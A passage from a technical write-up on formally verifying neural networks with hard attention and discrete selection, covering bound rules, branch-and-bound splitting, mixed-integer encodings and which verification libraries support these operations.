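The soft and hard outputs differ by at most the total attention weight on everything but the winner, times D, the largest distance between the winner's value and any other value. With a margin of 1 and values up to 60 apart, that is at most about 0.02. So if a verifier proves that the soft output is at least 9.1, the hard output must be at least 9.

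In Transformer Programs, a match scores 1 higher than a non-match, but the distance penalty that selects the closer of two matches may separate their scores by only 1/n. With eight positions and a temperature of 0.1, the simple bound at that smaller margin is about 2, which is again vacuous. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would require a temperature of about 0.014.

Such a low temperature makes the soft model harder to verify. Dividing the scores by 0.014 turns a score interval of width 1 into one of width 71, and straight lines fit the exponential very badly over that range. The endpoint rule remains exact for given score intervals, but Ataei's error bound is useful only while the scores change little. The soft model becomes difficult to bound in much the same way as the hard model.

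The verifier must also prove the margin for every input in the set, not just for test examples, because the two models can differ on a single input near a tie. In a network with several layers, it must prove a margin at every hard selection, allowing for differences that arise earlier. If those differences shift each later score by up to r, the later margin must exceed 2r to guarantee that both models select the same position. Extraction also rounds the learned tables to discrete ones. This bound does not cover the resulting differences, but experiments with exact solvers have measured them.

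A proved positive margin also makes the selection stable, so the verifier can bound the hard model directly. Transferring a certificate from the soft model to the hard one is therefore mainly useful to someone who already has the soft model's certificate. It does not help with contested selections, where some input in the set reduces the margin to zero.

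## Hard attention and splitting on the selected position

A hard attention head has no exponentials or division to relax. A verifier can bound it by combining the rules for argmax and gather:

1. Bound every score and find the candidate set, using the head's tie rule.
2. If the set has one member k, the output is vₖ.
3. If it has several, the output lies in the convex hull of the candidates' values.

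For plain numbers, the hull is the interval from the smallest candidate value to the largest. For vectors, it contains every weighted average of the candidate rows. The fused selection rule adds linear bounds that link the output to the scores.

With a stable selection, backward substitution passes the output's coefficient to vₖ without error. Softmax attention chains five relaxations, and the error from each can reach the output. A hard-attention head still needs bounds on the query-key products, but only to find the selected position. Once the bounds leave a single candidate, their looseness doesn't affect the output.

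The table compares the two kinds of attention on the running example, with scores (2.4, 0.5, 1.8) and values (10, −50, 12). The softmax ranges are exact and come from the endpoint rule.

| Each score moves by up to | Candidates | Hard attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | {1} | 10 | [2.4, 7.3] |
| 0.5 | {1, 3} | [10, 12] | [−1.9, 8.6] |
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | [−50, 12] | [−14.6, 9.9] |

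When the scores can change by 1, the second position can be selected, and the hard-attention range becomes the wider of the two. The −50 belongs in that range because the model returns it for some of these scores.

### When the hull is harmless

With candidates 1 and 3, the model returns 10 or 12, but the hull also contains everything in between. Whether this matters depends on what the network does next. Suppose that the values are fixed and the rest of the network is an affine function f of the selected value. For weights zᵢ that are not negative and sum to 1,

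f(z₁v₁ + … + zₙvₙ) = z₁f(v₁) + … + zₙf(vₙ)

A weighted average is never below its smallest member, so f reaches its minimum over the hull at one of the candidates. If every candidate can actually be selected, checking a property such as f > 0 over the hull is as precise as checking it on the candidates alone. The same is true of any convex property, meaning one that holds at every point between two outputs whenever it holds at both.

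The hull does cause trouble if the next step treats 11 differently from 10 and 12. Suppose that a second table uses the selected number as a row index, and that its rows 10, 11 and 12 hold 1, −1 and 1. The model always returns 1, but a verifier that starts from the hull has to allow −1. Two ReLUs are enough to create the same problem:

ReLU(y − 11) + ReLU(11 − y)

This is the distance from y to 11. It equals 1 at both actual outputs and 0 at 11, so the true property "the distance is at least 1" fails on the hull. A tighter convex bound on y cannot fix this, since any convex set containing both outputs also contains their midpoint, 11.

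Under the averaging tie rule, however, 11 is a real output at an exact tie, so the verifier must keep it.

The hull can also be loose when the values vary with the input. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], and a head with two positions whose scores equal their values:

s₁ = v₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = v₂ = −x₁ − x₂

The head returns the larger value, which is never negative. Either position can be selected, and both values range over [−2, 2], so the candidate rule gives [−2, 2]. The rule includes values that position 1 holds only when it is not selected.

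### Error through a second selection layer

Suppose a second hard attention head uses the number y from the first head as its query. It has three positions, with keys 10, 11 and 12 and values 3, −50 and 5. The score of each position is minus the distance between y and the position's key.

| y | Scores | Output of the second head |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0, −1, −2) | 3 |
| 11 | (−1, 0, −1) | −50 |
| 12 | (−2, −1, 0) | 5 |

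The model returns 3 or 5, but the verifier computes the interval [−50, 5]. Every point in the first head's hull is within 1 of a real output, yet the second head's lower bound is 53 too low. In a continuous network, the slopes of the later layers limit how much an early error can grow. Hard selection removes this limit because a small error can make the verifier include a row that the model never selects, whatever values that row holds.

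One-hot variables are less prone to this problem, since a weighted average of two one-hot vectors never equals a third. Suppose the first head returns the token "a" or "b", and the second head has one position matching each of "a", "b" and "c". Over the hull, the three scores are z, 1 − z and 0. Separate intervals put the first two in [0, 1], so the candidate rule keeps the third position as a possible tie. This error comes from the intervals rather than the hull, because the first two scores average 0.5 everywhere in the hull. Comparing the third score with that average rules out the third position, as in the earlier example with three scores.

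A lookup table that reads a single one-hot variable is harmless too, because the lookup is a matrix multiplication, which is affine. But the feed-forward tables in Transformer Programs can read several variables. Suppose one head returns "a" or "b", another returns 1 or 2, and a shared tie always pairs "a" with 1 and "b" with 2. Bounding the heads separately also allows "a" with 2 and "b" with 1, so the verifier has to include two table entries that the model never uses.

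Stable heads stop errors from spreading, because any looseness in their scores disappears at the selection. Some heads are stable for every input. For example, the first head in the recall program by Friedman and colleagues compares only the positions of the query and the key, so it selects the same positions whatever the tokens are.

### Top-k selection and expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models select the k highest-scoring experts and combine their outputs. The margin rule for a single winner also applies to these models if the margin is replaced by the boundary gap, the difference between the k-th highest score and the next one. If no score changes by more than e and the gap is above 2e, the same experts are selected. For the scores (5, 4, 2.5, 1) and k = 2, the gap is 1.5, so the selection stays the same if each score changes by less than 0.75. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse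 Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025) uses this rule in a proof about routing stability.

The size of the gap varies by token. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that an error that leaves one token's experts unchanged can change those of a token closer to the boundary.

The weights of the chosen experts still vary when the set is stable, so the layer is not exact in the way that a stable hard attention head is. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that these weights change smoothly while the set stays the same and may jump when it changes. A verifier could use the softmax rules for a stable set, but would need a separate case for each possible set if the set is not stable. A layer that picks 4 of 60 experts has 487,635 possible sets for each token.

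*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing these sets by certifying a larger pool that should contain the chosen experts. The method is statistical and does not use bound propagation. It masks random words many times and estimates how often each expert is among those the sentence uses most. It then applies a version of the 2e rule to these frequencies to show that experts outside the pool can't enter the top group when a few words change. Finally, it tests whether the prediction is stable when the model may use only the pool.

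On a sentiment task with Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model with 60 experts per layer, requiring exactly the same experts certified none of 100 sentences. Using a pool of 12 experts certified 64, and attacks broke 4 of those certificates. Ordinary smoothing certified 94, and attacks broke about a third of those.

The paper attributes the broken certificates to routing changes, but the cause may instead be a constant that these methods estimate from samples, since a correct smoothing guarantee holds for any function, even a discontinuous one. The pool also covers the experts that a sentence uses most, so a single token may still go to an expert outside it.

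### Splitting on the winner

When the hull is too loose, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. As with the step function, halving the input region leaves the tie in at least one of the halves. In the example with scores x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, the tie is a diagonal line through the input square. If the verifier cuts the square into a grid of N × N cells, the line runs through N of them:

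| Cells in total | Cells that the tie runs through |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 |

The share of such cells falls, but their number grows roughly as N to the power d − 1, where d is the number of inputs. Whether smaller cells help depends on the values. In this example, both values are close to 0 near the tie, so the error shrinks with the cells. With fixed values 10 and 12, every cell that contains the tie still has the hull [10, 12], so the lookup that fails at 11 fails in all of them, and halving the cells would never be enough to finish the proof.

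The verifier can instead split on which position wins. The case "position i wins" adds one constraint for each rival j:

sᵢ ≥ sⱼ

Within that case, the output is exactly vᵢ. The running example splits into one case with output 10 and another with output 12, and neither allows an output of 11. The constraints are linear in the scores but not always in the network's inputs, because the scores may contain products of queries and keys.

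Neighbouring cases overlap at ties. This is sound for the leftmost rule because one of the overlapping cases always has the right winner. The averaging rule needs extra cases because neither of the two overlapping cases contains its output of 11 at the tie. Any group of the m candidates might tie, so there can be up to 2ᵐ − 1 cases instead of m.

Existing verifiers do something similar for max. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) turns the maximum of two values, x₁ and x₂, into ReLUs, one of which takes x₁ − x₂ as input. Splitting that ReLU at 0 determines which value is larger. For four values, the method takes the maximum of each pair and then compares the two results. These three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, but only four values can be the maximum, so splitting directly on which value is largest can produce fewer cases.

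### The mixed-integer encoding

An exact solver can represent the choice of winner by variables that must be 0 or 1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives such an encoding for the maximum t of several scores:

t ≥ sᵢ for every i

t ≤ sᵢ + Mᵢ(1 − zᵢ) for every i

z₁ + … + zₙ = 1, with every zᵢ equal to 0 or 1

Mᵢ is the highest upper bound among the other scores, minus the lower bound on sᵢ. If zᵢ = 1, the first two lines force t = sᵢ, so position i has the highest score. If zᵢ = 0, the added Mᵢ is large enough that the second line, called a big-M constraint, imposes no restriction.

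The encoding was meant for max pooling, but its variables zᵢ already form the one-hot vector of the argmax. To turn it into hard attention with fixed values, it is enough to add

y = z₁v₁ + … + zₙvₙ

*Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (2022) uses an output equation of this form for functions that are constant on each piece. If the values vary, each product zᵢvᵢ needs further constraints, and McCormick envelopes are exact here because zᵢ is 0 or 1.

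In the running example, M₁ = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and M₃ = 3 − 1 = 2. Substituting z₃ = 1 − z₁ and writing d for s₁ − s₃, the constraints reduce to

d/2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1 + 2d

together with 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1. This is the convex hull of the step function again. If the solver lets z₁ be a fraction, it starts with the same relaxation as a bound-propagation verifier. The encoding becomes exact only when the solver fixes z₁ to 0 or 1.

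Smaller values of M leave the solver fewer fractional values to rule out. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) computes a constant for each pair of functions from the largest possible difference between them. Suppose s₁ = x + 1 and s₂ = x with x in [0, 10], so index 2 is never selected. Subtracting the intervals gives M₂ = 11, which allows z₂ to be as large as 10/11. Bounding the difference directly gives M₂ = 1, which forces z₂ to 0 before the solver does any splitting.

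The whole problem is a mixed-integer linear program only if the scores are also linear or piecewise linear, which products of continuous queries and keys are not. In a Transformer Program, however, the query and key entries are 0 or 1, so linear constraints can represent their products exactly. For entries a and b, the constraints w ≤ a, w ≤ b, w ≥ a + b − 1 and w ≥ 0 force w to equal ab.

### Using the constraints in bound propagation

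Splitting on the selected position makes the selection exact, but bound propagation does not automatically use the new constraints on the input. When the head that returns the larger of x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ selects position 1, its output is y = x₁ + x₂, and the constraint s₁ ≥ s₂ means that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Ordinary backward substitution does not use this constraint, so it still gives a lower bound of −2. The input box cannot be shrunk to fix this, because the inputs that satisfy the constraint reach every side of the square.

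Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem for ReLU splits by adding the constraint to the bound with a multiplier β. If a quantity g is not negative, then subtracting βg from y can only lower it, for any β ≥ 0. The minimum of y − βg over the whole box is therefore a sound lower bound on y within the case. Here g = s₁ − s₂ = 2(x₁ + x₂), so

y − βg = (1 − 2β)(x₁ + x₂)

The bound is −2 when β = 0, −1 when β = 0.25, and 0, the true minimum, when β = 0.5. The verifier tunes β by gradient ascent and can stop at any point because every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound.

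The multiplier β can also show that a case is empty. With s₁ = x + 1 and s₂ = x, selecting position 2 requires s₂ − s₁ ≥ 0, which simplifies to −1 ≥ 0. The lower bound becomes y + β, which grows without limit as β increases. No real output can satisfy such a bound, so the case contains no inputs. This removes the need for the separate linear programming check that *Fast and Complete* used for contradictory splits.

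The paper compares verifiers on 100 robustness problems for a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Verifier | Average seconds | Average cases | Timeouts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound with a linear programming solver | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36 |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 | 119,523 | 17 |
| β-CROWN, faster splitting strategy | 118 | 208,018 | 3 |

β-CROWN examines many more cases than the solver-based method but spends far less time on each.

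A verifier can apply the same idea to hard attention by adding a node that computes sᵢ − sⱼ and requiring it to be nonnegative. The bounds are sound for the same reason as before. The completeness proof does not apply here because it relies on the network becoming linear once every ReLU has a known sign. In an attention head, the products of queries and keys remain nonlinear even after the selected position is fixed.

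Splitting those products as well requires a more general method. Shi, Jin and colleagues built one, called GenBaB, in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024). It splits the interval [l, u] of an input to a nonlinear operation at a point p, giving [l, p] and [p, u]. Before verification starts, it builds a table of the points that minimize the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. During verification, it estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound, and it propagates the constraints from the splits using multipliers, as β-CROWN does.

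Among the feed-forward networks, splitting helped most on one with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations. GenBaB verified 60 of 100 difficult image-classification problems on this network, compared with 4 without splitting. The tests also covered vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the number of problems each method verified. The last column excludes problems for which an attack found a counterexample.

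| Vision transformer | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | Possible at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Splitting ReLUs accounted for nearly all of the improvement on these transformers. Splitting the operations inside attention and normalization added only one or two solved problems per model.

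None of the operations in these tests was an argmax, and GenBaB's method of choosing split points would also need care with one. For two candidates, the split on d = s₁ − s₃ must be at exactly 0, because a split at 0.01 would leave the interval [l, 0.01], which still contains the step function's full jump. Even with a split at 0, both halves contain the tie, so a rule based only on the interval [l, 0] must still allow position 1 to win. The verifier has to record that the other half already covers the tie and treat position 3 as the winner throughout [l, 0].

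### How many cases there are

Every contested selection multiplies the number of cases by its number of candidates. A model with 8 query positions, 2 heads per layer and 2 layers makes 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 selections. If each has two candidates, there are

2³² ≈ 4.3 billion cases

With three candidates for each selection, there are about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ cases. In the β-CROWN experiment, the verifier examined roughly 1,760 cases per second. At that rate, checking 4.3 billion cases for a single property would take about four weeks, although the speed would differ with another network or newer hardware.

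For a small discrete model, trying every input can take less work than checking every case. Eight positions with eight possible symbols each give 8⁸ = 2²⁴ sequences, which is 1/256 of the number of cases. At least 255 of every 256 cases therefore contain no real sequence. A verifier that encloses the tokens in a box may still be unable to discard some of these cases, because they may contain points in the box that are not tokens.

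Branch and bound seldom has to visit every case. If the property concerns the output at a single position, only two selections in the last layer matter, which leaves 16 + 2 = 18 selections and 262,144 cases. Heads that compare only positions add no cases. Splitting the first layer can also make the second one stable. In the example with keys 10, 11 and 12, fixing the first winner makes y exactly 10 or 12. The second head then has only one candidate, so two cases are enough, and the −50 disappears from both. A verifier can leave a contested head unsplit if its hull does not prevent the verifier from proving the property.

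Training might reduce the number of contested selections by widening the score margins relative to how much the scores can change. Multiplying all scores by 10 makes every margin ten times as large, but it also multiplies the score changes by 10, so the candidate sets stay the same. Training could encourage larger relative margins by penalizing a negative lower bound on the winner's score minus a rival's.

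In the word-substitution experiments, training on IBP bounds greatly increased certified accuracy, which shows that it can have this effect on a classifier's output scores. Those models did not use hard attention, so the results do not show that it would work for selections inside a network. In a Transformer Program, training can't widen the basic margin, because a match always scores 1 and a non-match 0. Training could only reduce the number of positions that might match, for example by learning heads that compare positions instead of tokens.

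## Which operations a verifier must support, and which tools support them

A verifier that handles affine layers, ReLU, max and products needs only a few new rules to cover hard selection. For each operation, the table gives the loosest sound rule and the tight rule from the earlier sections. "Where" returns one value if a condition holds and another if it does not.

| Operation | New rule needed? | Loosest sound rule | Tight rule |
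|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax at the output | No | Compare the score intervals | Bound each score difference by backward substitution |
| Argmax inside the network | Yes | Any index can win | Candidate set, narrowed by score differences |
| One-hot | Yes | Every entry in [0, 1] | 0 outside the candidate set, and all entries sum to 1 |
| Gather, fixed index | No, it is affine | Range of the whole table | Copy the bounds of the chosen rows |
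| Gather, perturbed index | Yes | Range of the whole table | Fused selection rule over the candidate rows |
| Comparison | Yes | Result in [0, 1] | Convex hull of the step function, with a split at 0 |
| Where | No, given a comparison | Range covering both branches | Product rule on the difference between the branches |
| Top-k | Yes | Any index can be in the top k | Count the rivals that certainly score higher |
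| Softmax attention | No | Range of all the values | Endpoint rule |
| Hard attention | Yes | Range of all the values | Fused selection rule, with a split on the winner |

The loosest rules are sometimes good enough. In the running example the values are 10, −50 and 12, so a verifier can prove that the output is at most 12 without using the scores.

### The smallest sufficient set

Comparison and multiplication, together with affine operations, can express every hard selection in the table. Let tᵢⱼ be 1 if position i beats position j and 0 otherwise. For i to the left of j, the leftmost tie rule gives

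tᵢⱼ = step(sᵢ − sⱼ) and tⱼᵢ = 1 − tᵢⱼ

A position wins if it beats every rival, so its one-hot entry pᵢ is the product of tᵢⱼ over all j ≠ i. Gather is then the sum of one-hot entries times rows:

y = p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ

The other operations follow in the same way. If the index arrives as a whole number k, the one-hot entry for row i is step(k − i + ½) · step(i − k + ½), which is 1 only when k = i. "Where" with condition c and branches a and b is ca + (1 − c)b. Position i is among the top k if fewer than k rivals beat it, which is one more comparison:

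step(k − ½ − the number of rivals that beat i)

Attention that resolves ties by averaging divides by the number of tied positions, so the verifier also needs a rule for the reciprocal. Softmax attention needs rules for both the reciprocal and the exponential.

If a verifier's rules for comparison and multiplication are sound, any chain of them is also sound, so the verifier can never certify a false property about a selection. But the bounds are loose. In the running example, the scores lie in [2, 3], [0, 1] and [1, 2.5], and the only possible outputs are 10 and 12, while interval bounds on the comparisons and products give an output range of [0, 22].

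Linear relaxation recovers only part of the lost precision. Solving all the linear constraints together, with McCormick envelopes for the products, gives about [2.2, 12]. The lower end is too low because positions 2 and 3 could tie at a score of 1, which leaves the comparison between them undecided even though position 1 scores higher than both there. The relaxation can therefore treat position 3 as losing partly to position 1 and partly to position 2, which lets the three weights sum to only 0.22.

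The encoding is also large. With 100 positions, one selection requires 4,950 comparisons and 9,800 products before the multiplication by the table. A fused selection rule finds the candidates in two passes over the scores and gives [10, 12] here. The rule isn't required for soundness, but it is the most useful one to add.

A verifier that already supports max can reduce the number of comparisons by comparing each score with its best rival:

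pᵢ = step(sᵢ − the largest of the other scores)

Under interval bounds, this formula gives exactly the same result as the candidate rule. In the example, s₂ minus the larger of s₁ and s₃ lies in [−3, −1], so p₂ is 0, while p₁ and p₃ can each be 0 or 1. The formula needs a correction for ties, because two tied positions would both get weight 1 and the model would return the sum of their rows.

### Rewriting a selection in supported operations

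Instead of adding a rule, a user can rebuild the model from supported operations, as Le and colleagues did with their convolution. More of hard selection can be rebuilt this way than one might expect, given that argmax is discontinuous.

Take multiplication first. If v always lies in [L, U] and p is 0 or 1, a ReLU can replace the product:

pv = Lp + ReLU(v − L − (U − L)(1 − p))

The right side is L + (v − L) = v when p = 1 and ReLU(v − U) = 0 when p = 0. The bounds L and U must hold on the whole input set, or the rewritten model computes a different function.

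The step function is harder, because no ReLU network equals it on all real numbers. On whole numbers, however, it has an exact replacement:

step(d) = ReLU(d + 1) − ReLU(d)

This is 0 for d = −1 and below, and 1 for d = 0 and above. Transformer Programs can use it because their scores are 0 or 1. If a distance penalty of |i − j|/n is used to choose the closest match, multiplying every score by n makes all differences whole numbers. Ties between equally distant matches on either side and sequences with no match each require a few more comparisons. The result is a network of ordinary operations that agrees with the original model on every token sequence, so a current verifier can bound it without new rules.

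The rewritten step loosens the bounds because it takes fractional values between −1 and 0, such as 0.5 at d = −0.5. No token sequence produces such a difference, but the box around the tokens contains points that do. Splitting on the tokens removes the problem, since the differences are whole numbers once every token has a definite value.

### Moving the selection into the property

If the model selects only once, near the end, the verifier may not need to bound the selection. α,β-CROWN accepts properties that combine inequalities with "and" and "or". Li and colleagues use this to express implications. For example, they rewrite "if the state is inside a trigger region, then it satisfies a safety condition" as "the state is outside the region, or it satisfies the condition".

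The same rewriting works for an argmax. Let gᵢ be a number that is positive exactly when the property holds for the result of selecting row i. The property holds for the whole model if, for every i,

some rival scores higher than i, or gᵢ > 0

When position i is selected, no other position scores higher, so the second part must hold. To prove that the running example's output is above 9, the verifier checks one such statement per position. The statements for positions 1 and 3 hold because 10 and 12 are above 9. The statement for position 2 holds because s₁ − s₂ is at least 1. Interval bounds prove all three, and the network given to the verifier contains no argmax.

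When no single part of an "or" holds on the whole input set, α,β-CROWN splits the set until one part holds on each piece. Li and colleagues require the model to return a single tensor, so a user would join the score differences and the values gᵢ into one output. Every tied position must satisfy the property, which is a cautious way to treat ties.

With this approach, the network has to compute the result for every possible selection. That is reasonable for a controller with five actions, but two selections in a row with eight positions each already need 64 results, and the 32 selections in the earlier small transformer example would need far too many.

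### What current tools support

α,β-CROWN gets its bounds from a library called auto_LiRPA, which works on models written in PyTorch, a common deep-learning framework. Two newer libraries, boundlab and TorchLean, also implement bounding rules. TorchLean is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can state theorems about their code and have a computer check the proofs. CAISAR is a platform that turns specifications into queries for existing provers.

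| Tool | Date of the evidence | Gather with a fixed index | Gather with a perturbed index |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN | 2026 | Yes | Not documented |
| boundlab | May 2026 | Yes | No |
| TorchLean | May 2026 | Yes | No, by its own statement |
| CAISAR | About April 2024 | Yes, as a matrix product | No |

Li and colleagues list multiplication, matrix products, max, softmax and gather among the operators that α,β-CROWN supports, but not argmax, one-hot, comparison, "where" or top-k. They describe the list as partial, so the tool may still support the missing operators. They group gather with reshaping, slicing and other operations that only rearrange data, which suggests a fixed index, but they do not say whether the index may depend on the input. It is safer to assume that the index must be fixed until a test on a small model shows otherwise.

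auto_LiRPA clearly supports the product rule, since its *Bound Options* describes a setting that saves memory when both factors of a matrix product are perturbed. Comparison is therefore the only operation in the smallest sufficient set without documented support.

Support for max has also improved, but a verifier that supports max does not necessarily support argmax. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) derives linear bounds for max pooling, proves they are the tightest possible for a single neuron, and reports up to 78.6 per cent higher certified accuracy than earlier methods.

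auto_LiRPA does handle one lookup whose index varies, the embedding table at the input of a language model. It does so outside gather. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* lists a perturbation class for synonym substitution, which stores the allowed words and uses them when the library turns a linear bound into a number. This works because the property supplies the candidates. For a selection inside the network, the candidates depend on the bounds on the scores, and the perturbation class does not compute them.

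In boundlab, the caller passes the index when creating the gather operator, and the operator uses that index for every input. In the May 2026 code, the library's scatter operator, which writes entries to given positions, is incorrect when two entries go to the same position. The forward pass keeps only one of them, but the backward pass sends the coefficient back to both. If both entries lie in [1, 2], the true result lies in [1, 2], but backward substitution gives [2, 4]. The backward pass is correct when each position receives at most one entry.

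Of these tools, TorchLean documents its limits most explicitly. *Slice / gather / split operator bounds* gives rules for gather with a concrete list of indices, and states that the library does not model indices that come from data. The accompanying theorems prove that the output has the right size, for instance one entry per index, but not that the bounds contain the true values, although this is easy to see for an operation that only copies values. TorchLean's *CROWN Operator Index* groups the other rules into activations, arithmetic, batch normalization, pooling and reductions, with no group for comparisons. For max, *Reduction operator bounds* uses plain intervals.

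CAISAR's developers rewrote gather as a matrix product, probably because more provers accept matrix products than gather. Alberti, in *[ir] Encode gather via matmul*, a code change from about April 2024, replaces the selection of one input entry with a matrix product between the input and a vector that has a 1 at the chosen position and 0 everywhere else. CAISAR uses this selection to connect a specification's variables to a network's inputs, so the position is always a known number.

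Marabou, the solver to which Amir and colleagues added the sign function in 2020, comes closest to supporting hard selection. The step function is (sign(d) + 1)/2, and their convention that sign(0) is 1 matches the leftmost tie rule. A second layer of steps can combine the comparisons without any products, since position i wins if at least n − 1.5 of its n − 1 comparisons succeed:

pᵢ = step((the sum of tᵢⱼ over all j ≠ i) − (n − 1.5))

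With fixed values, the output is a linear function of the weights pᵢ. Sign functions and linear equations are therefore enough to encode the whole selection exactly, provided the scores are linear or piecewise linear. Marabou might not solve such queries quickly, though, because each comparison that could go either way adds another sign to split on.

### Adding a custom operator

Users of auto_LiRPA can add the missing comparison rule themselves. Following auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, the steps for the step function are:

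1. Write a PyTorch function that computes the step, with a method that gives the operation a name in the ONNX graph, so that auto_LiRPA can recognize it as a single node.
2. Write a PyTorch module that calls this function, and use the module in the network.
3. Write a bound class that contains the bounding rules.
4. When wrapping the network, pass a dictionary that links the operation's name to the bound class.

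Most of the work is writing the bound class. auto_LiRPA requires one method each for the ordinary computation, IBP and backward substitution, plus a fourth if the user wants to propagate linear bounds forward from the inputs.

The interval bound propagation (IBP) method is easy to implement because the step function never decreases. The library has a default rule for such operators, which evaluates the operator only at the two ends of the interval. For example, if d lies in [−0.5, 2], the result lies in [0, 1].

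The backward method receives the coefficient that later layers place on the step, along with bounds on d, and returns a coefficient for d and a constant. For d in [−0.5, 2] the two sloped lines are

d/2 ≤ step(d) ≤ 1 + 2d

Suppose the verifier is computing a lower bound on the output. If the coefficient of step(d) is 3, the method uses the lower line and returns the coefficient 1.5 with constant 0. If the coefficient is −3, it uses the upper line and returns −6 with constant −3. At d = 2 this gives −15, although the true value is −3. The constant bound step(d) ≤ 1 gives −3 everywhere. Both upper bounds are sound, so the method should choose between them according to the interval and the later layers.

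The default IBP rule would be wrong for argmax. In the running example, the lower bounds of the scores are (2, 0, 1) and the upper bounds are (3, 1, 2.5). Position 1 is the largest in both lists, so the default rule returns 1 as the only possible index. But the scores (2, 0, 2.5) are possible, and they select position 3. A bound class for argmax therefore has to compute the candidate set. If it returns only the interval from 1 to 3, gather will again include row 2.

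A fused selection operator avoids passing the index on, but its backward method has access only to bounds on its input nodes. If those inputs are the candidate values themselves, the method can only subtract their intervals, which loses most of the fused rule's advantage. The network should therefore compute v₃ − v₁ in a separate affine node and pass the result to the operator, so that the library bounds the difference by backward substitution. Score differences should be handled the same way. This requires the library's full CROWN method, because the faster CROWN-IBP method bounds intermediate nodes with intervals.

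The operator also has to reproduce the model's tie rule. ONNX's *ArgMax* returns the first of several tied positions by default, but a setting makes it return the last.

### When a tool treats a computed index as constant

A verifier that lacks a rule for an operation usually stops with an error message. A wrong assumption about the index is worse, because the verifier finishes normally and returns a certificate for a different model.

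This can happen before verification starts. auto_LiRPA uses a sample input to read a model's structure. If the model's code turns the result of an argmax into an ordinary Python number before using it, PyTorch can record the number instead of the calculation. In the running example, the sample scores (2.4, 0.5, 1.8) select position 1, so the recorded network always returns 10. If each score can change by up to 1, the verifier certifies that the output is at least 9, but the real model returns −50 for the scores (1.4, 1.5, 0.8).

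Gather operators that take a fixed index make the same mistake easy. In boundlab, a caller could compute the argmax at the original input and pass the result to the gather operator, which would accept it like any other index. auto_LiRPA marks each node as perturbed or unperturbed, but its documentation warns that a default setting of the ordinary forward computation may accidentally clear these marks on intermediate nodes. A custom rule that checks the mark to decide whether an index is constant could then wrongly treat a perturbed index as constant.

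A search for counterexamples has to run on the original model, because the recorded network always returns 10 and the search would find none there. A simple test is to evaluate the original model on random inputs from the set and check that every output lies within the certified bounds. In the running example, if the scores are spread evenly over their intervals, position 3 wins about 8 per cent of the time, so 100 samples would almost certainly reveal the error. This test could still miss a selection that changes only in a tiny part of the input set.

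A more reliable test is to trace every index in the computation graph back to its source. If the path leads to a perturbed input, the verifier must apply a rule for perturbed indices or stop. The test must also cover the original code, because an index recorded as a constant no longer has a path to the input in the graph.

A constant index is sound if the verifier has first proved that the selection is stable. It is also sound in one place where the winner can change. To avoid very large numbers, implementations of softmax subtract the largest score from all scores before taking exponentials. Subtracting any number c leaves the weights unchanged:

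exp(sᵢ − c) / (the sum of exp(sⱼ − c)) = exp(sᵢ) / (the sum of exp(sⱼ))

A verifier can therefore use s₁ as the shift inside softmax for every input, even where s₃ is larger. Replacing the maximum with s₁ anywhere else would be unsound. For the scores (2, 0, 2.5), the maximum exceeds s₁ by 0.5, but a verifier that made this replacement would certify that the two are always equal. None of the bound options auto_LiRPA lists assumes that one particular score is always the largest. Anyone who finds such a shortcut in a tool's code should check that the tool applies it only to the shift inside softmax.

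### What the competition benchmarks test

VNN-COMP results are the usual evidence that a verifier works well, but they cover only the operations in the benchmarks. According to ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA*, a copy of the library's project page, α,β-CROWN won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It ranked first on all 21 benchmarks in 2024 and on every scored benchmark in 2025.

The competition's robustness problems apply argmax to the output. The rankings do not show whether any benchmark up to 2026 also contains a selection inside the network whose index depends on the input. The benchmarks named on the project page are large image classifiers and a power grid problem, and their brief descriptions there contain no sign of such a selection.

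Inspecting the network files would show whether a benchmark uses hard selection. An argmax or top-k node whose result feeds into later layers is a hard selection, and so is a gather node whose index depends on the network's input. The presence of a gather node alone is weak evidence, because many exported models use one with a constant index to pick out part of a tensor. Until there is a benchmark with an index computed from the input, a high rank is not evidence that a tool bounds hard selection soundly, and developers have little reason to add a rule for it.

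## Checking discrete models exactly with SMT and SAT solvers

An SMT or SAT solver can work with tokens themselves, whereas a bound-propagation verifier encloses them in a box that also contains points that are not tokens. If a model has a finite vocabulary, a fixed input length and only discrete steps, a logical formula can describe everything it computes. The user adds the negation of the property to this formula and asks the solver for an input that satisfies both. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds for every input of that length.

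A SAT solver takes formulas whose variables are all true or false. An SMT solver also accepts numbers and arithmetic, so it suits models that count or add up scores. Both try values, work out the consequences, and record the reason for each contradiction they reach. A single recorded reason can rule out a huge number of inputs.

### Turning a model into a formula

Every part of a Transformer Program, the kind of model that Friedman and colleagues convert into Python, has an exact translation:

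| Part of the model | What it becomes in the formula |
|---|---|
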